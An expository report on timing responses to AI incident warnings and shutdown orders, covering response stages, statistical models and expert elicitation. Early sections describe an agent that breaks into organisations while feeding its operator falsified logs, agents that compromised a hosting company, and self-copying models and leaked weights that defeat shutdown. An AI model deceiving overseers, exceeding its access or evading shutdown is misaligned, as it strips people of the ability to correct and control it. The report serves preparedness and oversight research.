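# Estimating how quickly AI companies and governments respond to incident warnings and shutdown orders

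## What is being timed, from first warning to a stopped system

When an AI system causes harm, or looks likely to, people's chance of stopping it before the harm becomes irreparable depends partly on how fast the harm spreads. It also depends on how long companies and governments take to notice the trouble, agree that it is real, choose a measure and carry it out. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, sort cases of lost control over AI by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). The cases range from "deviations", which people can contain fairly easily, to events that are permanent and as severe as human extinction. Delay can make an event harder to interrupt, since a system that runs on one company's servers on Monday may have copies elsewhere by Wednesday.

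There are few records of how AI companies and governments have responded to incident warnings and shutdown orders. They include a shutdown order in June 2026 and a series of incidents that summer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that existing models of incident response do not fit the particular risks of the most capable AI systems. Analysts who want numbers therefore ask experts. Response time is the time between two events, and an expert can give a useful number only if the question names both.

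An AI actor is an organisation that can stop or restrict an AI system, such as the developer that trained the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also lists inference providers, which host and run models, and deployers, which offer models or applications to the public. Outside evaluators and government bodies are AI actors too if they have the power to halt a system. An incident warning is information reaching an AI actor that a system has caused harm, may cause it, or is acting outside its permitted scope. It can be an automatic alert or an email from a victim such as Hugging Face, the model-hosting company whose systems OpenAI's agents compromised in July 2026.

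A shutdown order is an instruction from someone with authority to stop a system or withdraw access to it. That authority may be the company's own chief executive or, in future, a state. In November 2026, the Governor of California proposed in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that California should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The proposal still needs legislation. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers' plans for AI "kill switches" leave unclear who would activate them, what they would shut off and when their use would be justified. Anyone timing a shutdown needs to know the first two.

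### The six stages

Guides to incident response divide the work into different stages. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists detection, verification, response and recovery. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) starts earlier, with preparation, and combines the decision and its execution into one step. For timing, it helps to use finer stages, because the people who decide to shut a system down are seldom the ones who do it.

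| Stage | Who usually acts | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitoring staff, an evaluator, a victim | The harm or danger first arises | A warning reaches an AI actor |
| Confirm | Security and safety staff | The warning arrives | Staff conclude that the event is real and know which system is behind it |
| Decide | An executive, an official, sometimes a judge | Confirmation | Someone with authority chooses a measure |
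| Pass on | The person who decided, and everyone down the line | The decision | The last party that must act has the instruction |
| Carry out | Engineers at the developer, cloud provider or data centre | That party has the instruction | The last successful use of the system |
| Verify | The developer, an evaluator, a government body | The reported stop | Checks find no remaining use |

Response time can vary widely depending on which events mark its start and end. In an invented case, an AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions on its own, starts probing an outside company's servers at 02:00 on Monday. The victim's email reaches the developer at 09:00. Staff trace the activity by 15:00, an executive decides at 20:00 to withdraw the model, a cloud provider that also runs it learns of the decision at 22:00, and the last request succeeds at 23:30. Checks finish at 08:00 on Tuesday. The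 developer could correctly report a response time of three and a half hours, from the decision to the last successful request. Two other figures would be equally correct: the victim's fourteen and a half hours, counted from the arrival of its email to that same request, and an investigator's thirty, counted from the first probe to the end of the checks.

Detection is the hardest stage to put a date on, and it can be the longest. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while feeding its operator falsified logs. No warning arrives, so none of the later stages begins. Actors also receive their first warnings at different times. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers in California have 15 days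 to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the November proposals would cut this to 48 hours. Under the current limit, officials may receive their first warning two weeks after the company does.

There is more opinion than measurement on the middle stages. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), which tests language models on records of cyberattacks, found that the software analysed an incident in under a minute. It also claims, plausibly but without timing data, that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the total response time. When an order comes from outside the company, both the official's decision to issue it and the company's decision to comply or go to court need to be timed. Under California's proposal, an order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes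 emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

Passing on the instruction can be slow because it may not be clear who should receive it. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that the party with technical control over a given switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the system. Whoever issues an order has to find out where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that measure and how to reach them. An out-of-date telephone list can add hours to this process. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, accordingly recommend that the US government set up a hotline with trained staff, agree in advance on the triggers for its emergency plans, and hold regular drills.

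Verifying a shutdown takes additional time because other systems can still be acting on instructions the agent sent before it stopped. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* notes that halting an agent may not cancel a payment it has already instructed another system to make. A dashboard may also show no activity while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions.

### What "shut down" can mean

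A company can truthfully announce that it has shut a model down while the model is still running somewhere. The announcement most often means that customers can no longer use the model through the developer's website or programming interface. O'Brien and colleagues call this full market removal. They mention two early examples, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, pulled in 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, pulled in three days. Both times appear to be counted from release, so they measure how long the products were on the market and are weak evidence of how fast anyone reacted to the first complaint.

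After a company withdraws a model from customers, its own staff and agents can still use it. Stopping internal use is a separate step, and it was the one that mattered in the Hugging Face incident because the agents were running in OpenAI's internal tests. Stopping training is also separate, since a training run may use other machines and involve other teams. The run ends when the computation halts, whether or not customers still have access. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* that the shutdown procedures California wants from developers would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access, in coordination with cloud providers.

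None of these steps affects the weights, the file of numbers that a model has learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can start the model again. A company can lock the weights, so that nobody can load them without new approval, or destroy them. The time taken to lock them is measured until the last person or program with access has lost it, which may be days after customers lose the service.

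In the widest sense, stopping a system includes stopping copies that others hold. A cloud provider may run the model under contract, and a business customer may have its own licensed version. In the scenario of Colgan and colleagues, the developer has licensed its model to a smaller firm and has no operational control over the version that goes wrong. Somebody must then persuade or compel the firm, the data centre or the network operators to act. Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the electricity as the last resort, and even that can fail. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their connection to the grid.

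For openly released weights, this last clock may never stop. Anyone may have downloaded the file, copied it and run it on private hardware, and no register of the copies exists. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions they discuss would be "largely unenforceable". Stolen weights are no easier to trace, since the thief has every reason to hide them. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so the places to search are, as Colgan and colleagues put it, more numerous, smaller and less visible. An analyst can still time something useful, such as how long the main download sites take to remove the file, but should label the result "time to reduced access".

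A system that copies itself poses the same problem at higher speed. Colgan and colleagues concede that shutting it down is unlikely to work if it can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

### Automatic cut-offs and deliberate orders

Some systems stop automatically. US stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall far enough, power grids disconnect equipment when the frequency strays too far, and a nuclear reactor shuts down when its readings leave the safe range. Gruetzemacher calls these automatic stops circuit breakers and recommends them for accidents, such as when many AI agents react to one another faster than people can follow. He recommends deliberate measures against a system that actively resists control. A person with authority orders these measures, and they stay in place until checks show that the threat is gone.

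With an automatic cut-off, someone makes the decision in advance by setting the threshold, so the only delay left is the machine's. *AIR* (2026), a system that handles incidents caused by AI agents, measures a check time and a "response time". The check time runs from when a rule is triggered to when the system finds that an incident has occurred. The response time covers only the actions that contain the damage and restore the earlier state. These correspond roughly to the "confirm" and "carry out" stages above. Timing starts when a rule is triggered, so it leaves out harm that no rule anticipates.

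Responding faster can mean making more mistakes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of cyber defence in which a language model judged alerts from 73 attack cases. The median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes when a human reviewed every alert, and 8.9 minutes when the model's confident verdicts took effect automatically. But the automatic policy contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 under human review, partly because the model closed real attacks as harmless. About 2 of its 16 interventions a day also hit innocent targets, such as an engineer working on an incident. The simulation assumed the human reviewers' delay, so the 28.7 minutes was not measured in real people. The trade-off itself is credible, and it gets worse the more a shutdown would disrupt. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuited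 to shutting down power or other critical infrastructure, where a false alarm could itself be catastrophic.

### Putting numbers on a delay

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgments as probabilities or ranges. For a response time, the expert usually gives quantiles, which are values with a stated chance that the true time is shorter. If the 95% quantile is 48 hours, the expert thinks there is a 95% chance that the response will take less than 48 hours. The 50% quantile is the median. An expert is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often the events happen, so over many responses, about 95% should finish within the expert's 95% quantiles.

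Response times are skewed to the right, meaning that most are fairly short and a few are very long. A delay cannot be less than zero, but an unreachable manager, a holiday weekend or a lawsuit can stretch it almost without limit. Obstacles also tend to multiply a delay: an unclear warning may double the time that every later step needs. For this reason analysts often use the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve. Two quantiles fix it. The median sets the centre, and the spread σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, follows from

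σ = ln(q95/q50) / 1.645

where q50 is the median, q95 is the 95% quantile, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve below which 95% of it lies.

If the median response time is 4 hours and the 95% quantile is 48 hours, their ratio is 12, its natural logarithm is 2.48, and σ is 1.51. The lognormal curve then implies a 12% chance that the response takes more than a day. Its mean is about 12.5 hours, three times the median, because the rare long cases pull the average up. A normal curve through the same two quantiles would put 44% of responses before the warning arrived. The lognormal suits a single stage better than a chain of stages, whose times add up, and adding the medians of six skewed stages will usually give a total that is too short.

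A case is censored if its full response time is unknown because the response had not ended, or was never seen, when the data were gathered. If a company is still searching for copies after ten days, the record should read "more than ten days". Dropping such cases makes responders look faster than they are. The medians in the cyber simulation have this problem because they cover only the attacks that the defence contained. Under each policy, the defence contained fewer than half of the 73 attacks, so neither policy reached the point where half of all attacks were contained.

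A lognormal curve also assumes that every response eventually ends. That may be false when a model's weights have been openly released or stolen, so the analyst then needs a separate estimate of the chance that the response ends at all. Suppose that chance is 80%, and the responses that do end follow the curve above. The chance of a stop within 48 hours is then 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, and there is no 95% quantile because only 80% of responses ever end.

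## Which uncertainties experts can assess and which are someone's decision

A response to an AI incident may never end, either because engineers search for copies of a model and fail to find them all or because the company decides not to search. Someone who has withdrawn a model from several cloud providers can help estimate how long it takes, because the time depends on software, contracts and staffing. This is an assessable uncertainty, meaning one that an expert's knowledge helps to assess. Whether the company withdraws the model at all is a decision uncertainty, because it depends on what the company's executives choose. Analysts have argued for decades, mostly in work on terrorism and climate change, about whether experts can give useful probabilities for other people's choices.

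### Quantities with a true value and quantities somebody chooses

Morgan and Henrion (2012) sort the quantities in a policy model by kind in *The Nature and Sources of Uncertainty*, a chapter first published in their 1990 textbook *Uncertainty*. An empirical quantity, such as the failure rate of a valve, has a true value that could in principle be measured, so it makes sense to give it a probability distribution. A decision variable is something the client controls, such as the emission limit a regulator is about to set. It has no true value to be uncertain about, though some choices are better than others. A value parameter expresses what the client cares about, such as how much to spend to save one life.

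Morgan and Henrion advise against putting probabilities on decision variables and value parameters. The analyst should instead run the model with several values of each to see how the results change, and especially to find the value at which the best option changes. Averaging over a client's possible preferences would hide a disagreement that the client ought to settle. Slides on uncertainty from IRGC's *CRAG Symposium* (2018) similarly list separating issues of value from issues of fact as one benefit of treating uncertainty explicitly.

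The time engineers need to revoke every access key in a shutdown is an empirical quantity. How much evidence of harm the company will require before it acts is a decision variable if the company is the client. How much lost business it would accept to avoid a small chance of disaster is a value parameter. An outside expert who gives the company a probability distribution for either of the last two does not tell it what it should do.

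The same choice can need different treatment depending on who asks. Suppose an agency orders a developer to withdraw a model, and the developer can obey the order or contest it in court.

- **The client's own choice.** The developer asks how long the shutdown would take. Whether to contest is for the developer to settle, so the analyst works out the consequences of both options and gives neither a probability.
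- **Another party's choice.** The agency asks how long the shutdown would take. It does not control whether the developer contests, and it has to plan for both possibilities.
- **A choice that the estimate may change.** The agency publishes its estimate, and the developer's lawyers read it before advising their client.

In slides on regulation and uncertainty, Morgan also separates cases where analysts know the relevant variables but not the values of some coefficients from cases where they are unsure which variables matter or how they are related. The second kind is much harder. For the agency, estimating how long engineers take is usually a problem of unknown coefficients. When estimating what a company will choose, the analyst may not even know whether the choice depends on legal advice, the share price, or one executive's temper.

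### The dispute over other parties' choices

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a computer-based assessment of the risk that terrorists would release any of 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a diagram of the possible branches in a chain of events, and experts supplied the probability of each choice the terrorists might make. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and recommended against using it.

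The council argued that terrorists are intelligent, watch American defences and adjust their plans, but that the assessment's probabilities rest on past events and so describe opponents who have not yet reacted. It concluded that for decisions this complex, the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It said experts should supply facts about threats, resources and technology, and a model of the terrorists' decision should turn these into a probability. The council still held that probability theory suits the task and that no alternative is needed.

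A software company, like a terrorist cell, considers the rules before deciding how to act. If a rival has just persuaded a judge to suspend a similar order, a developer's record of obeying orders becomes a poor guide to what it will do next. The council's method is easier to apply to a company than to a terrorist cell, because a company publishes accounts and argues its case in open court. But someone still has to estimate how much the developer fears a fine, and an error in that estimate will make the calculated probability wrong too.

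Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, go further than the council. They assume that an attacker acts on what he knows at the time, which may include things he learned after the experts were asked. The experts cannot account for information they do not have. Brown and Cox conclude that even well-calibrated experts may give probabilities that lead to bad decisions, and that defenders should hedge against what the attacker might know.

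They illustrate this with an attacker who can mount one of two attacks. Both sides believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts attack B and recommends putting all the protection there. But if the attacker can discover beforehand whether B would work, there is a 60% chance that he will choose B, and otherwise he will fall back on A. Protecting against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000.

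In the shutdown case, the developer's lawyers will read the order, look for a defect in the agency's legal authority, and advise challenging the order if they find one. An expert who knows only that the developer usually cooperates will predict that it will comply, and the agency may then prepare only for compliance.

Brown and Cox solve the example with ordinary probabilities, so it does not count against probabilities in general. They also urge analysts to model what an attacker may learn. Their stronger claim concerns cases where the defender does not know what the attacker could find out. In their example, the chances of attacks A and B could be 0% and 100%, 40% and 60%, or 30% and 42%, depending on what the attacker can learn. They call these possibilities an uncertainty set, and recommend the defence whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest. An agency could likewise plan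 for a range of probabilities that the developer will contest an order.

Brown and Cox point out in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), a reply to their critics, that analysts cannot condition on knowledge they do not have. This is true of every forecast. An expert who cannot see the memo from a company's lawyers about a shutdown order can still estimate that such memos recommend fighting the order three times in ten, and that estimate can be accurate. But the expert needs a record of similar cases, and there is hardly any for orders to shut down AI models.

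Citing Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasters, Brown and Cox also state that expert probabilities for what nations, combatants and leaders will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. That finding may not apply to a question about one company and one order over a few days, which is much narrower than most political forecasts. More troubling here is an evaluation they quote of a US military system for predicting crises. It found that a naive model could come close to the targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision, largely by predicting that whatever had been happening would continue. Such a model misses every outbreak and every end of a conflict. Similarly, a forecaster who always predicts that AI companies will obey may have an excellent score until the first refusal, which is the case the agency most needs to foresee.

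Past compliance rates can also mislead if different kinds of orders went to different kinds of companies. In an invented record that Brown and Cox use, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%. Yet elite attackers did better with B (91% against 50%), and so did ordinary ones (10% against 5%). A's overall rate was higher because elite attackers had mostly chosen A. A record of shutdown orders could have the same flaw. If officials have so far sent broad orders only to cooperative companies, broad orders may show a higher compliance rate than narrow ones, but that won't help predict compliance once officials start sending broad orders to every company.

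### The case for giving probabilities anyway

DHS (2008) is a technical response to a draft of the council's review. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), the paper that Brown and Cox criticised, gives a fuller defence. Its premises are that every probability is a degree of belief, whether it concerns an earthquake or an enemy's actions, and that intelligence analysts know something about terrorists and already advise governments, usually in words, on what terrorists may do. Because words are easy to misread, the paper concludes that analysts should give numbers, conditional on a stated baseline of defences and motives, and reassess them when the defences change.

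Their example of misreading is a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

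An agency that reads "the developer will probably cooperate" also can't tell how likely cooperation is meant to be, and a number would fix that. The baseline would have to include the legal power behind the order, the penalty for refusing and how much of the developer's revenue depends on the model. A new law would require a new estimate. Ezell and colleagues would show the old and new figures side by side, because it is hard to tell whether an adversary has noticed a change in defences. Showing both matters less for a regulated company, because its lawyers will certainly know about the new law. Kent's argument shows only that numbers are clearer than words, so the estimate may still be wrong.

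Ezell and colleagues also observe that experts find it easier to compare probabilities than to give absolute ones. An expert who cannot say how likely a developer is to contest an order may still be confident that the developer is more likely to contest an order to destroy a model's weights than an order to suspend access for a week. An agency choosing between those two orders may need only that comparison.

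The older and more general case for probabilities comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, worked out what follows if a player treats other players' moves as uncertain events. The philosopher Levi (1998) sets out their reasoning in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*. A rational player should choose the act with the best expected result, given her own probabilities for the others' moves. Rationality alone does not determine those probabilities. What the other players want, what they believe and whether they are rational are empirical questions, so she should use whatever evidence she has about how they behave. Rational players therefore need not end up at a Nash equilibrium, which game theorists commonly take as the solution of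 a game. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves in which no player would gain by changing only their own move.

Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment---Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this throws away the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. In the shutdown case, that information might be that the developer would lose far more by fighting than by obeying. The objection seems narrow to me once the agency treats the developer's rationality as evidence, which Kadane and Larkey's approach allows. Their approach does not allow the agency to treat it as certain, and companies do sometimes fight cases they should settle.

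Both camps would let the agency use probabilities for the developer's choice, provided that it models what the developer wants and may learn. They disagree about how much to trust an expert's direct answer when there is no record to check it against. For AI shutdown orders, the sceptics currently have the stronger argument, so an agency should keep such an answer separate from the engineers' estimates and check what would happen to its plans if the answer were badly wrong.

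### When the estimate changes the choice

Some forecasts become wrong because the person whose actions they predict reads them. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who reads the ranking. He picks the third attack because the defender will have prepared for the top two and the bottom two probably would not work. Any ranking the experts produce will therefore be wrong. If he instead picks the attack the experts think most likely to succeed, their top choice will always be right, even if they ranked the attacks at random.

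Publishing an estimate of a company's response time could slow the response or speed it up. If the agency announces that the developer will almost certainly obey within a day, the agency may drop its plans to cut off the developer's access to cloud providers, which would make refusing easier. If the agency announces that the developer would need three weeks, the developer may be embarrassed into holding drills.

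Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can generally still be accurate when people react to it, if their reaction varies smoothly with the forecast. Suppose f(p) is the developer's actual chance of obeying once the agency has published the figure p. If f is continuous, at least one p between 0 and 1 satisfies p = f(p), and publishing that p gives an accurate forecast. Brown and Cox's attacker jumps from one target to another, so no such point exists for their ranking. Even when f is continuous, the agency would have to know f to find the right p, and it has less evidence about f than about the developer's choice.

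Climate scientists have had this dispute too. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is, and that if experts don't supply probabilities, readers who know less will make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurement, whereas emissions depend on social and political choices that nobody can sample. They argued that assigning probabilities to those choices would suggest knowledge that does not exist.

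In a 2004 paper on whether adaptation to climate change needs probabilities, Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme distinguished gaps in knowledge and natural randomness from what they called "human reflexive uncertainty", which arises because people can respond to forecasts about themselves. In their view, a forecast that includes future human choices can at best be conditional on those choices.

Schneider's worry applies well to shutdown orders. A hurried official who reads "the company may obey or contest" will probably treat the two outcomes as equally likely, or forget the one that makes more work. But Grübler and Nakicenovic have a point where the reader controls the outcome. If the official can set the fine for refusing, she needs to see how compliance might change with the fine, not an average over the fines she might set.

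### Asking staff how fast their own employer would act

The people who know most about a laboratory's response times work there, and some of them would decide how it responds. Levi and another philosopher, Wolfgang Spohn, have argued that a person cannot coherently assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between.

One argument for this starts from the common practice of measuring a person's degree of belief by the odds at which she would bet. An executive who is offered a million dollars if her company obeys the order will ask whether the money outweighs her reasons to fight. The odds hardly matter, because she can win the bet by choosing to obey, so her willingness to take it doesn't measure a degree of belief. Another argument is that she doesn't need probabilities for her own choices, because choosing well depends on knowing what would follow from each option, not how likely she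 is to pick it. Levi adds that once she is certain she will not fight, fighting is no longer an option for her to deliberate about.

James Joyce, a philosopher of decision theory, replied in 2002 that people who are still deciding do have beliefs about what they will do, and that these beliefs differ from others mainly in that the person's own intention can make them true. Wlodek Rabinowicz argued the same year that the betting argument shows only that bets are a bad way to measure such beliefs, and leaves open whether the beliefs exist.

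Bets on other people's acts cause problems, just as bets on one's own do. *Assessing Strategic Risk* points out that offering a player a bet on her opponent's choice changes the game, and so changes both players' incentives. An analyst who pays laboratory staff for accurate forecasts of a shutdown should keep the payments small and should not pay anyone who can influence the result.

In interviews, the respondent's job matters more than the philosophical dispute. An engineer who has no say in whether the company obeys can predict that decision as any outsider would, but with more inside information. The chief executive's answer is partly a statement of intent and partly a prediction about colleagues, since several executives usually share such a decision. Joyce and Rabinowicz would allow it to be a prediction of the chief executive's own choice as well, but an analyst cannot tell how much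 of the answer is intent and how much is prediction. It is safer to record "we would shut the model down within an hour" as a commitment, ask what evidence would trigger it and who could overrule it, and then ask other people how likely the company is to keep it.

Staff also have reasons to give a flattering answer. In *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, a chapter on estimating the risk that nuclear deterrence fails, Booker warns that people typically overestimate what they can produce in a given time, and do so more when they are more involved or have more to gain. Laboratory staff who want to avoid regulation are closely involved and have much to gain. Officials are prone to a different error, assuming that others think as they do. In 1983 Soviet leaders suspected that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a surprise attack, partly because exercises were a good pretext for one under their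 own doctrine. Similarly, an official who would never defy a lawful order may find it hard to imagine a company doing so.

Booker also reports that experts often give inconsistent probabilities, such as 5% that an event happens and 90% that it does not. An easy way to catch this is to ask separately for the chance that a company obeys and the chance that it does not. With experts who do not normally use probabilities, she prefers to ask for odds or rankings instead.

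### Keeping the decision separate from the time

The simplest approach is to make the estimate conditional on the decision. The analyst asks, "Suppose the developer has decided to obey. How long until the last successful use of the model?" An engineer can answer this without guessing at anyone's motives. The question also has to specify the circumstances, because an expert who hears that the company obeyed may infer that obeying was easy. Companies probably do obey more readily when a shutdown is cheap and quick, so estimates based on past cases of obedience may be too short when a judge forces a reluctant company to comply.

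An analyst who does not want to put probabilities on the decision can list the possible decisions as scenarios and give a conditional estimate for each. The developer's list needs more than "obey" and "contest", because under rules like those proposed in California, a company could obey and sue at the same time.

| What the developer decides | What experts then estimate | How the response could fail to end |
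|---|---|---|
| Obeys, whether or not it also sues | Time to reach every provider and cut off all use | Copies are beyond its reach, or a judge suspends the order |
| Withdraws the model from customers but keeps using it internally | Time until internal use also stops | Nobody notices, or nobody orders it to stop |
| Keeps the model running while it sues | Time to a ruling, plus time to withdraw the model | The developer wins |
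| Ignores the order | Time until someone else, such as a cloud provider, cuts off the model | No one else can or will do so |

Planning for all four may be enough. If the agency needs to know how likely each one is, it can model the developer's incentives. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua) shows how to do this without assuming that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. The defender assumes that the attacker will choose whatever serves him best, but is unsure what he wants and believes. She describes that uncertainty with probability distributions, draws values from them many times, and works out the attacker's best act for each draw. Her probability that he will choose a given act is the share of draws in which that act is best.

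A crude version for the developer needs four quantities. Let L be its loss from withdrawing the model, K the cost of going to court, q the chance that the court suspends the order, and F the fine if it does not. Suppose that the developer keeps the model running if it wins, and pays the fine and withdraws the model if it loses. Contesting is then cheaper than obeying when

qL > K + (1 − q)F

The agency can ask accountants what the developer probably believes about L, and lawyers what it probably believes about K, q and F, then count how often the inequality holds across their estimates. This is the "output of analysis" that the National Research Council wanted. It also shows the agency what it can change to influence the developer, since a larger F makes contesting less attractive.

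The method creates a regress, because the attacker's best act may depend on what he expects the defender to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop at the point where the defender has no more information, use a deliberately uninformative distribution there, and test whether the result is sensitive to it. In their example, DHS is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. It gives an 80% chance to a type of attacker whose reasoning about DHS it can model in some detail, and 20% to a type whose reasoning it knows very little about. The method also assumes that the attacker always picks the best option, which is doubtful for a company, because executives with different interests may settle on something that none of them would have chosen.

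The remaining treatment is to forecast the decision separately from the time, using different experts and methods. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) splits the judgment about an opponent's action into smaller judgments and recombines them. *Using plural modeling for predicting decisions* combines the predictions of several models, because the analyst does not know which one best describes how the opponent decides. Role-play, in which people act out the parties' parts, is another way to predict the decision. Lawyers and former officials may be the right people to ask whether a company will fight an order, but they have no special knowledge of how long it takes to revoke access keys.

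With both pieces in hand, the analyst can combine them. Let T be the time from receipt of the order to the last successful use of the model, and let d stand for the possible decisions, listed so that exactly one of them will occur. Then

P(T ≤ t) = Σ P(d) P(T ≤ t | d)

The chance that the model has stopped by time t is the chance of each decision d multiplied by P(T ≤ t | d), the chance of a stop by time t if that decision is made, summed over all the decisions. One value of d should cover the case where no response ever comes, for which P(T ≤ t | d) is zero for every t.

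The formula also shows when the dispute over the developer's choice matters. With only two decisions, let p be the chance that the developer obeys, and write

P(T ≤ t) = p P(T ≤ t | obeys) + (1 − p) P(T ≤ t | contests)

If p, the probability that the developer obeys, rises by ten percentage points, the forecast probability of a stop in time rises by a tenth of the difference between the two conditional probabilities. In the first minutes both are close to zero, so the developer's choice barely affects the forecast. If the harm would spread over several days, a stop in time might be nearly certain if the developer obeys and nearly impossible if it contests the order. The forecast would then depend almost entirely on p, and further work on the engineers' times would be wasted.

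Because the result is a straight-line function of p, an expert who is torn between 60% and 80% can give 70% if both seem equally plausible. The National Research Council made the same point about DHS, which had asked experts for probability distributions over probabilities when their averages would have produced the same answer. The average is not enough if the agency sends orders to several companies that take the same legal advice, because they are more likely to all contest than multiplying their average chances would suggest. An agency that wants to hedge in Brown and Cox's way should also keep the 60% and the 80%, and check its plans against both.

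A single estimate that combines the engineers' speed with the company's willingness to obey hides which of the two an expert doubts. Two experts may both give a 60% chance of a stop within two days for different reasons. One may be sure that the company will obey but think its engineers will often be late, while the other is sure that the engineers will be on time but thinks the company may refuse. Better shutdown tools would address the first problem, and a stronger legal power would address the second. The combined estimate is also hard to learn from, because if the model is still running on the third day, nobody can tell whether the expert misjudged the engineers or the executives.

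## How experts are asked for times, and how accurate their answers have been

Suppose an agency wants to know how long a developer that has decided to comply would need to withdraw a model from every cloud provider that runs it. An engineer can give an estimate in a minute, but one reliable enough to plan around takes longer to get, because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow and people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

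### One elicitation from start to finish

The analyst begins by choosing experts. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, a set of recommended methods for assessing medical treatments, recommends choosing people who know the subject over people trained in probability. Here, those people are engineers who have revoked access to a model, staff at the cloud providers who would receive the instruction, and whoever manages the contracts.

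The next step is to define the start and end events, such as when the on-call engineer receives the instruction and when a customer's last successful request occurs. The same guidance advises asking for quantities that experts might observe directly. An engineer can picture a number of hours, but probably not the spread of a lognormal curve.

The experts then practise on a few questions whose answers the analyst knows. Most people find that the truth falls outside their ranges far more often than they intended. The practice questions must differ from those the analyst will use to score the experts.

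Each expert now answers alone, giving the extremes before the median, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For the 95% quantile, the analyst might say, "Imagine that the withdrawal took four days. What happened?" An engineer who had 20 hours in mind may remember a reseller whose technical contact left last year, and raise her answer to 30 hours. The analyst restates this as a one-in-twenty chance that the withdrawal takes longer than 30 hours, and she can change her answer again.

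The experts then compare reasons and revise their estimates. Discussion can widen their ranges as well as narrow them. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of threats to coastal ecosystems, found that experts agreed more but were less certain after working as a group. Agreement can also come from deference, as when everyone moves towards the most senior engineer's estimate without learning anything new.

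Finally, the analyst combines the answers, usually by averaging the experts' probability distributions. If one expert gives a 60% chance of withdrawal within eight hours and another gives 90%, the equal-weight average is 75%.

### Four protocols

Many written procedures exist for asking experts for estimates, and they draw heavily on one another. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, for example, takes its seven steps from several earlier protocols. Four procedures are particularly useful to compare because they differ in how the experts interact and in who combines their answers.

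| Step | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA | Classical Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | Each expert answers alone and writes down reasons | Each expert answers alone | Each expert looks into the evidence and answers alone | Each expert answers the main questions and a set of seed questions |
| Exchange of views | A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary | The experts meet with a facilitator | The experts discuss one another's anonymised answers | The analyst may interview experts singly or together |
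| Revision | Experts revise over several rounds | The group works towards a shared judgment | Each expert privately gives a second answer | The method does not require any |
| Final answer | The analyst summarises the last round, often by its median | The group agrees one distribution | The analyst averages the second answers, often with equal weights | The analyst averages the distributions, weighted by scores on the seed questions |

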